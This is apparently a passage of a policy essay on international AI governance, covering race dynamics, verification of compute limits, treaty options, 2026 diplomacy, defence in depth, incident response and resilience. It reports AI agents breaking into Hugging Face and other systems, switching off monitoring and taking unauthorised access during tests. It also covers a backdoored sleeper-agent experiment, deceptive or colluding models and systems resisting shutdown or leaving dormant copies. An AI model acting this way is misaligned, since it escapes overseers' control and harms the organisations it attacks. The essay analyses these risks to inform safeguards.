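Economists call this movement of work to places with laxer rules "leakage", and the example assumes a lot of it. If the tenth developer took over all the other nine's work and was as careful as they had been, its risk would be 18.3%. To reach 20%, it would also have to be less careful. If only half the work moved, the total risk would be about 12%, well below where it started. The rules would stop reducing the total risk when the tenth developer's risk reached 16.8%, which would mean that about 90% of the work had moved.

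A government that controls fewer developers can also help. Rules for five of the ten would reduce the total to 10.5%, and the other five would each have to nearly double their risk, to 3.8%, to cancel the benefit.

Acting alone is therefore worthwhile for a country unless nearly all the work moves abroad, or a large part of it moves to someone much less careful. The case for acting alone is stronger when most of the harm would fall at home, as with fraud, or when developers abroad depend on something the country supplies. The United States, for example, supplies AI chips, which GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* credits with making the American lead in AI possible.

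Countries need to coordinate when the harm crosses borders, the work can move, and a country able to host the work would accept it. Loss of control could meet all three conditions. An agreement would need to include only the countries where a developer could find enough chips, electricity and skilled people, and there are currently few of them. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that President Trump has suggested no country except China is close to the United States in AI.

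### Why states race

Two governments may both race even though each would prefer that neither did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful development is worth 10 to each of two states. A state that races while the other holds back gains a lead worth 20, and the other loses 5. If both race, neither gets ahead and each gains 10. Each racing state also adds a 5% chance of a disaster that costs both sides 100, so each side loses another 5 for every state that races. The table shows the result for one state:

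| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | −10 |
| Race | 15 | 0 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 0 when they could have had 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Shared beliefs about the danger can change which choice is better for each government. If both governments thought that each racing state added a 12% chance of disaster, racing alone would be worth 8, less than the 10 from mutual restraint. A government that expected its rival to race would still race, because it would lose 14 by racing and 17 by holding back. It would do better to hold back only if it was more than 60% confident that the rival would too. If both governments thought each racing state added a 20% chance, racing would be the worse choice whatever the rival did, and they would have little need for a treaty.

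If one government accepts the 20% risk estimate and its rival accepts the 5% estimate, the first will hold back while the rival races ahead. The more worried government therefore has good reason to fund research that both sides will trust.

The closest work to such research comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts from all regions, and Bengio is a co-chair. Its first brief, described in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examined the Hugging Face intrusion and concluded that stopping it did not guarantee that people could reliably keep agents under control. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. The brief gives two rivals the same account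 of the evidence, though this is well short of a probability they could both accept.

Beliefs about the value of a lead matter as much as beliefs about the danger. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said in November after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. If the lead in the example were worth 30 instead of 20, a state could gain by breaking mutual restraint as long as it believed the risk was below 20%.

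Verification and penalties reduce the temptation to cheat. If both states in the first table have promised to hold back and inspectors catch one cheating, the other starts racing too and the cheater gets 0. With a chance *v* of being caught, cheating is worth 15(1 − *v*) on average, which is less than the 10 from holding back once *v* exceeds one third. If getting caught also brings sanctions that lower the cheater's payoff by another 10, any chance above 20% is enough. Inspectors can therefore miss most violations and still deter them, but only if they catch the rest before the cheater gains a decisive lead, because after that it has little to fear when its rival starts racing.

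Sharing the benefits instead makes the lead less valuable. If a state that got ahead had to hand over 6 units of its gains, racing alone would be worth 9 and would no longer be the better choice. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) proposes benefit-sharing as one way to prevent an AI arms race. But a country with a decisive lead could refuse to share, so the sharing would have to begin while the two sides are still roughly equal, for instance by giving the other side access to models.

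### Checking that nobody is cheating

Large AI projects are easier to verify than most software because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. The main methods are at very different stages:

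| Method | What it can establish | What it would miss | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing power a country has | Smuggled or secretly made chips, and chips rented abroad | Chip makers have sales records, but there is no international register |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Undeclared sites, and what the chips are doing | Inspectors could start now if states let them in |
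| Checking what chips compute | Whether a training run stays within agreed limits | Disguised work, and dangerous work below the limits | Mostly designs and prototypes |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What a project is for | Small secret teams, and staff too frightened to talk | Other treaties and laws already use them |
| Intelligence | Large hidden sites, and sometimes plans | Small sites and most changes to software | States use it now, without anyone's consent |

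Counting chips starts when they leave the factory. Suppose a country registers a million chips and secretly moves 1% of them. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random from the register and look for them, they will find at least one missing about 95% of the time, since the chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But sampling the register can't reveal chips that were never on it.

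Counting chips also doesn't show who is using them. On November 16, 2026, the American government restricted overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also required licences for chip exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Experts quoted in WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) said the new rule on remote access had closed a significant loophole. An agreement that counted only the chips inside China would have the same loophole.

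Whether inspectors can safely ignore a small site depends on how quickly its chips could complete a large training run. An H100, one of Nvidia's older AI chips, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. So 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, while 1,000 chips would need only a month. A hall of 1,000 chips uses roughly 1.5 megawatts, no more than many factories, so neither satellite pictures nor electricity bills would reliably reveal it. An AI agreement would therefore need to give inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites as well as declared ones. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere.

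Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing, because the same hardware can run a model for customers or train a dangerous one. In one design, the developer keeps records of a training run. Inspectors pick a few segments at random and repeat them on a computer that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. Another design attaches devices to the cables between chips to measure traffic, since large training runs usually move far more data between chips than ordinary use does. A third builds the checks into the chip, which could sign a record of its work.

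All three have to work without revealing the model or its training data, and they depend on equipment that both sides trust. China has an obvious reason to suspect a lock designed in America, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese one.

Even perfect checks on computing power would become less useful as training became more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years to keep that ability out of reach. Inspectors would have to check more ordinary computing projects each time the limit fell.

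People can reveal violations that monitoring equipment misses. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Western governments learned how large it was after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Human sources may become less useful for AI, because a project in which AI agents do most of the research needs fewer people who could defect.

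These gaps are the reason for using several methods together. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but acknowledge that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

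If four methods each have an independent 40% chance of exposing a secret project within a year, together they have an 87% chance. If the project is at an undeclared site, inspections and attached devices both fail, and the chance falls to 64%. That would still be enough to deter cheating in the invented game. But if the project takes only three months, the two remaining methods have just a 23% chance of exposing it in time, which is too low to deter cheating without an added penalty. Faster AI development would therefore weaken verification even if inspectors remained equally skilled.

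### Five kinds of agreement

Governments could agree on anything from a telephone line between them to a complete halt in AI development. The stricter the agreement, the more a state could gain by breaking it, and the better the verification has to be.

| Agreement | What states promise | What others must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | To warn each other of serious incidents | Very little |
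| Shared testing standards | To test models in comparable ways | Who ran the tests, and how |
| Non-proliferation | To keep dangerous models and chips from others | Exports, security and resale |
| An international agency | To follow common rules and admit inspectors | Declared sites and suspected hidden ones |
| A halt | To stop developing more capable AI | Chips, data centres and research |

Incident notification is the easiest to agree on because neither side wants to start a war by accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says that without notification, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that an American company's agents had not entered sensitive Chinese infrastructure as a deliberate attack. But nobody can report an incident they don't know about, and OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover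 the Medicare intrusion. A government may also keep quiet to hide a weakness, or claim that a real attack was an accident. Notification can stop an incident from becoming a conflict, but it does little to prevent further incidents.

Shared testing standards would help settle disputes like the one over self-copying models. Governments could start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But the most important tests are sensitive. A good test of whether a model can help make a weapon is partly a guide to making one. Under a common standard, every country's tests would also miss the same risks.

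A non-proliferation regime would try to stop more countries and groups from getting dangerous AI. It would resemble the bargain in the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy. It would work best against terrorism and other misuse. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, because the countries most likely to build an uncontrollable system would be the ones allowed to continue developing AI.

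The countries left out would also object. Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Controls on chips may make future verification harder. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tries to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If it catches up, foreign governments won't be able to use sales records to count its chips.

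An agency modelled on the IAEA could set standards, employ inspectors and build up expertise that no single government controls. The comparison with nuclear energy is imperfect, because AI models can be copied over the internet and enriched uranium cannot. The IAEA also cannot enforce its findings. It can report a country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. An AI agency with the same arrangement could put pressure on a smaller country but could not force the United States or China, the two leading countries in AI, to comply. It might also take too long to become effective. The IAEA opened in 1957, and the treaty that greatly expanded its inspections took effect only in 1970.

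The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be extremely dangerous. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor smaller ones, and register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The arithmetic above shows why the plan sets this number so low. People could keep using today's AI. The plan would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limit on computing power ineffective.

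The ban on research is the hardest part to accept. To enforce it, inspectors would have to watch researchers rather than just count chips in a building, and a government could use that surveillance against its critics. A halt would also delay medical and scientific benefits, and participating countries would have to decide what to do about a nuclear-armed state that refused to join. If the agreement collapsed, everyone could start racing again with better chips than before.

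The plan's supporters can reply that these problems are smaller than the danger, and if they are right about the danger, the weaker agreements are inadequate. The institute believes its plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but accepts that later advances could weaken it and that governments lack the political will. Under a separate statement, reported in Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*, a prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and public approval. That sets conditions for ending the ban, though somebody would still have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

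### What governments have agreed

On September 21, 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries as supporters at the launch, though some reports changed this to 22 countries. The supporters included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

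The declaration asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, and asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also urges UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). These proposals cover much of what an international regime would need, but the declaration is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

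The organisers deliberately kept the text mild and chose not to ask for a slowdown. Stubb personally prefers a UN body like the IAEA, but he left the body's form open so that countries with doubts about the UN would not stay away. He hopes that the United States and China will join, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and making developers liable. He is right that governments should not wait for a treaty to do this. Because most frontier developers are American, firm enforcement in the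 United States would address more of the danger than all the signatories could together. But it would not reach Chinese developers, and the signatories cannot force the American government to act.

Governments, researchers and large AI companies made a further pledge in Paris on November 9 to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

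The United States and China have been holding their own talks. Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, in talks that excluded export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, and China's foreign ministry confirmed both. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what the two sides would tell each other.

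Two months later, the governments had still not explained this in public. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. On November 17, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. Bessent expected the November talks to cover testing before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither.

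Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific economies. The reports of their meeting do not define an incident. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This went further than the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

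There is little evidence that the two sides agreed on the same thing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China, in its account, said the countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. Nobody has said whether a commander must approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult in any case, because a drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second.

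Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement was still a notable change, since Trump had insisted that regulation would help China win. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

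### Calls to slow down, and the reasons for refusing

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 from employees of several rival frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would let the world pace AI development, according to Fortune (2026). It doesn't yet ask any company to slow down. The signatories are especially worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control them.

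This is a modest and sensible request. The verification methods that need the most work would take years to develop, and governments cannot sign a treaty that depends on them until they exist. Someone who opposes a slowdown today can still want the option later.

In September's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic could adopt only the first without anyone else's agreement. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking competition law, and they have no more protection from a rival that cheats than states do. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists Altman and Elon Musk among the other technology leaders who called for slower development that month. All of them run companies that kept competing, as the prisoner's dilemma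 would predict even if their calls were sincere.

Trump has given an economic reason for refusing. He told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Afterwards he said he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent cites security, arguing that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

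Bessent's argument has some merit, because defenders with better models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them. But he supported it with the false claim that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their models hacked other organisations during tests. In terms of the game, he leaves out the danger that his own side creates by racing.

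The claim that the United States is far ahead also weakens the case against slowing down. A country with a twelve-month lead could spend three months on safety and still be nine months ahead. Only a country with a small lead has to choose between safety and staying ahead, and it has the most to gain from an agreement that also slows its rival. The Straits Times quotes Chan as saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, but Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

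China's public case is mainly about access. Xi told APEC leaders to keep technology development open, and he promotes open-source AI as a way for poorer countries to catch up. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an account in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that in Shenzhen he also called for China and the United States to work together against AI's safety risks. That same week, his government objected to the new American limits on remote access to chips. A halt would leave China in second place, so Beijing would probably want chips or a share of the benefits in return for agreeing to one. The United States kept chip controls out of September's talks.

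## Preparing for safeguards to fail

Treaties, licences, triggers and monitoring can all fail, and no known measure would reliably make up for their failure. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American experts to find the most promising measures, because how well any of them work is still uncertain.

A regime that cannot count on its safeguards has to limit the damage when they fail. This assumes that some safeguards will fail and that preparation can reduce the harm. The first assumption is hard to dispute. Even if a safeguard has a 99% chance of stopping each dangerous incident, there is a 63% chance that it lets at least one through in a hundred. Preparation can reduce the harm from fraud, model theft and attacks on hospitals, but not from a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover.

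### Layers that fail together

Engineers usually use several safeguards, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once. They call this defence in depth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer protects a model with safety training, a filter on requests, a monitor and a sandbox. If each layer fails 20% of the time and the failures are independent, all four fail together 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of the time. Now add a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, meaning one event or false assumption that defeats several safeguards at once. Here it defeats all four, perhaps because the developer adjusted every layer using tests that the model recognised as tests. If *c* is the chance of the common cause, *f* is the failure rate of each layer and *n* is the number of layers, the chance that everything fails is

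*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*ⁿ.

This comes to about 5.2%, which is 32 times as high as before. A fifth layer with the same weakness lowers the figure only from 5.15% to 5.03%, but one that the common cause does not affect lowers it to about 1%. Even if that unaffected layer failed half the time, it would lower the figure to 2.6%, while a layer that was perfect except for the shared weakness would lower it only to 5%.

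Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined which of seven conditions could cause each of seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended to fail. They found that the cheapest methods share the most failure conditions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Another method replaces the human raters with an AI that follows written principles, and in weak-to-strong generalisation a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if AI abilities jump suddenly, if a model learns early on to fake good behaviour, or if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. They could also fail if checking work is no easier than doing it, or if training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general.

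Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which layers failed together. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. RLHF, training on good examples and training on deliberately difficult inputs did not remove the behaviour, even when combined.

Other methods fail for different reasons. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is faking, though the two systems might collude. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal activity directly, so collusion does not affect it, but it might fail on a deceptive model. Together, the two methods would cover every condition on the list except bad generalisation from training. But when Dung and Mai wrote, they knew of no leading model that used debate.

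Dung and Mai call their study exploratory, and it uses argument rather than measurement. It can show that two methods might fail for the same reason but not how often they would, so a regulator cannot get a value of *c* from it. The study is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. They count this among the methods that avoid the shared failures, but they also write that it may be prone to deception and collusion.

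A regulator can measure some of the overlap in what safeguards miss by asking which attacks got past more than one of them. Suppose testers make 1,000 attacks and each of two monitors misses 200. If the monitors fail independently, both should miss the same attack about 40 times. If they both miss the same 150, the second monitor adds little, because it catches only 50 of the 200 attacks the first one missed, even though its own score is unchanged. Testers can also switch off one layer to find out whether the others still stop the attacks.

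Rules can make safeguards less likely to fail together. Kolt and colleagues warn that safety failures may be correlated in systems with the same underlying model, so a regulator could require that a monitor use a different model from the one it watches. That model may be less capable, and if it belongs to a rival, using it may mean showing the rival confidential transcripts. It also matters that monitors are controlled separately, because OpenAI's agents managed to switch off monitoring in 2026, and a second monitor within their reach would not have added much protection. Safeguards outside the AI system, such as a laboratory supplier that checks who is ordering synthetic DNA, are less likely to share its weaknesses.

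Dung and Mai would also keep some methods in reserve, for example in case models begin to resist shutdown. Some of the most distinctive methods are expensive or produce less capable systems, so a company racing its competitors has little reason to develop them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects develop them instead.

### What to agree before an incident

Once a safeguard has failed, people who may never have met have to work together quickly. The table sets out a response in order.

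| Step | What responders do | What they must settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice that a system is acting outside its limits | Who watches, and who answers an alarm at night |
| Classification | Decide how serious the incident is | A common scale, with examples |
| Notification | Tell authorities, victims and other developers | Contacts, deadlines and protection for secrets |
| Containment | Stop the harm from spreading | Who may order a shutdown, and what must keep running |
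| Recovery | Remove the threat and restore services | Backups, and a test for when it is safe to reconnect |
| Inquiry | Find out why the safeguards failed | Which records to keep, and who may see them |

Company policies barely cover most of this. Mengesha finds that the main developers have clear internal triggers and name who decides, but have not agreed with anyone outside on what to do if prevention fails. The paper bases this on the leading policies but does not audit them systematically. OpenAI has since adopted rules for pausing its own work during an alert, which are useful but do not cover what a power company or cloud provider should do. Mengesha blames incentives, since a company that keeps staff and equipment on standby pays for them itself while everyone shares the benefit.

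Older industries have established ways to classify incidents, report them and coordinate a response. Nuclear authorities use a common seven-level scale, so engineers and officials in different countries understand "level 5" the same way. The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. In the United States, each infrastructure sector has a lead agency that brings its operators together. Mengesha finds no shared vocabulary or agreed route for raising the alarm about AI failures that cross from one sector to another.

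AI regulators cannot simply copy these arrangements. Nuclear and health officials built theirs over decades, partly by learning from disasters. They can also usually recognize a reactor fault or an epidemic, whereas an escaped model that has done nothing harmful yet is harder to classify. The health regulations also show that signing an agreement can achieve little, because countries still cannot do all that they promised.

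Mengesha's proposed registry of response plans could start small, with a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. The exercises matter most, because a company can file an impressive plan that it has neither the staff nor the intention to carry out, and a drill is the easiest way to discover this.

### Containing a system that may resist

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that the right way to contain an incident depends on its cause. Some losses of control are accidents, such as when trading agents react to each other faster than people can follow. Automatic circuit-breakers suit these because disconnecting the agents stops the problem. American stock exchanges already pause trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day. An AI system that deliberately resists control can adapt to a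 fixed rule, so Gruetzemacher recommends planned escalation, from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies.

Responders may not know at first whether a system is malfunctioning or resisting. They could start with the automatic measures, which are quick to reverse, and escalate if the activity reappears elsewhere. A more serious weakness is that Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework and expects the response to work even when detection is poor. The Hugging Face intrusion was over before OpenAI noticed it, so there was nothing left to contain.

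Joshua Joseph, an AI scientist at Harvard, says in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that to switch off a rogue agent, people would have to trace the harm to the agent, find the hardware it runs on and the person responsible, and be able to force the hardware to shut down. If the agent ran in a foreign data centre, investigators might be unable to force a shutdown even if they managed the other steps. Governments would then need an agreed contact abroad, which the US-China incident channel might eventually provide.

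Shutdowns also do damage, so officials may hesitate to order them. Suppose a shutdown would prevent harm *L* if the threat is real and would itself do damage *C*. An official who wants to minimise the expected loss should order it if the chance that the threat is real exceeds *C*/*L*. If closing a region's data centres would do damage of 20 and prevent harm of 100, that chance must exceed 20%. If hospitals and payment systems have backups that reduce the damage to 5, it need only exceed 5%. Backups let a government act on weaker evidence, which often means acting earlier. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument for food supplies, medicines and electricity.

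Recovery should wait until responders have removed the threat. A hostile system could leave dormant copies on other machines, so reconnecting everything as soon as the alarm stops may restart the incident.

Governments have planned for some of this, but unevenly. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) urged the US federal government to plan for loss of control by borrowing from fields such as counter-terrorism, where officials prepare for attacks without knowing when or how they will come. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends better protection for model weights. This matters for containment as well as prevention,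 because a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy.

The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* points out that, despite the new reporting laws, there is no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. The voluntary practices that American agencies published in October 2026 advise operators but fall well short of such a plan. RAND has been running exercises in which participants play the president's senior security advisers during an AI crisis. For cross-border crises, Chatham House suggests using existing bodies such as the Financial Stability Board, which could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI without waiting for a treaty.

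### Patching before a capability spreads

Resilience means recovering from harm that nobody prevented, but much of the work comes beforehand. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Unlike policies that try to change which systems exist or who has them, adaptation takes both as fixed and changes other factors that affect the harm. The paper divides adaptation measures into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying their effects.

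Software security shows how this works. When a leading model learns to find flaws that human experts missed, its developer can let defenders use it before the public gets it. They look for flaws in their own software and repair them, and they have until attackers obtain a similar model. Suppose they need *h* months to patch half of the vulnerable machines, and another *h* months to patch half of the remainder. If attackers get the capability after *t* months, the share of machines still vulnerable is

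2^(−*t*/*h*).

After a four-month head start, a bank that patches half of its remaining unpatched machines every month has about 6% of its machines still vulnerable. A hospital that takes a year to patch half has 79% still vulnerable. Doubling the head start or halving the hospital's patching time would reduce its figure to 63%. To reach 6% through delay alone, the hospital would need a head start of four years.

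Schools, power companies and small government offices often have the hospital's problem. Money for staff and replacement equipment would help them more than a report listing their flaws. Patching also creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the update.

Society can also adapt to the risk that AI helps someone build a biological weapon. Someone who gets advice from a model still has to obtain materials and equipment and make the weapon work. Governments can require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and control access to dangerous materials. These measures work just as well whether a terrorist learned from a model or a textbook.

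### The argument for resilience over non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also object to licensing, want AI policy to centre on resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they expect AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They know that many experts disagree, and they try to allow for being wrong in their policy argument.

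To handle the disagreement, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove false. They argue that compromise is unlikely to work when a measure, such as keeping powerful AI in a few hands, reduces one danger but worsens another. They also argue that governments can't weigh the options by probability, because estimates of the risk are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. And they think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

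Governments can meanwhile try to reduce the uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and further measurements effectively ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor think research might likewise show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. They would have governments fund studies of how criminals use AI, require companies to report harmful events, and pay researchers with opposing views to work together. They would also count the evidence a policy produces as one of its benefits.

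They sort resilience measures into four groups. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting institutions such as the free press
- building technical expertise in government and among researchers
- preparing direct defences, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth group includes competition, open models and having several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, but cautiously recommend them for now.

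They mainly criticise non-proliferation, by which they mean any attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open models. They repeat their objections to licensing, that cheaper training makes enforcement hard and that many products would share the flaws of a few models, much as computer worms could once spread across the world because so many machines ran Windows. Enforcement would also have to become steadily harsher. Non-proliferation is also a single point of failure, because one leak of a model's weights could defeat the policy and leave a society that had relied on it with few other defences.

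The Hugging Face case gives them some support. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the company could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models against its attackers and had to use Chinese ones, because the American government had made developers limit their models' cybersecurity abilities. Although the restriction was aimed at attackers, it hindered a defender. But giving trusted defenders access in advance would have solved that problem without giving everyone the same tools.

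In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that governments neglect resilience because it needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. They accept that testing before release could give defenders time, but they think this time is short because attackers lag only months behind the best models. They treat chip controls as a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree.

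A regime that relies on non-proliferation alone has a single point of failure. A government can avoid this by combining non-proliferation measures, such as licences or chip controls, with other safeguards. These measures may be a valuable addition because they fail for different reasons than a hospital's backup system does.

Their own standard also counts against the fourth group. They want policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong, but publishing the weights of a powerful model could do great harm if their view of AI is wrong. They suggest being ready to change course, but nobody can recall published weights. A designer can accept the first three groups and still require a licence for open release.

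### Harm that outruns recovery

The strongest reason for keeping some prevention is that society cannot recover from everything. Some harms are too large, such as an engineered epidemic that kills doctors as well as patients, and others come too often. A hospital network that needs eight months to recover from an attack can cope with one every two years, but if one comes every six months, it never finishes repairing the damage. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of economic life, so the danger of frequent harms deserves more attention than it gets.

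Narayanan and Kapoor expect warnings before a disaster that large. In their 2025 essay, they argued that a system would have to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone gave it serious power. But the agents of 2026 took access that nobody had given them, and they did so during testing, before the companies had released the models involved.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to these events in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now consider it plausible that AI will favour attackers over defenders in cybersecurity, at least enough to justify urgent action. They want developers to be liable for what their agents do.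 They also want more money for AI control, meaning methods of restraining an agent whether or not it is well-intentioned.

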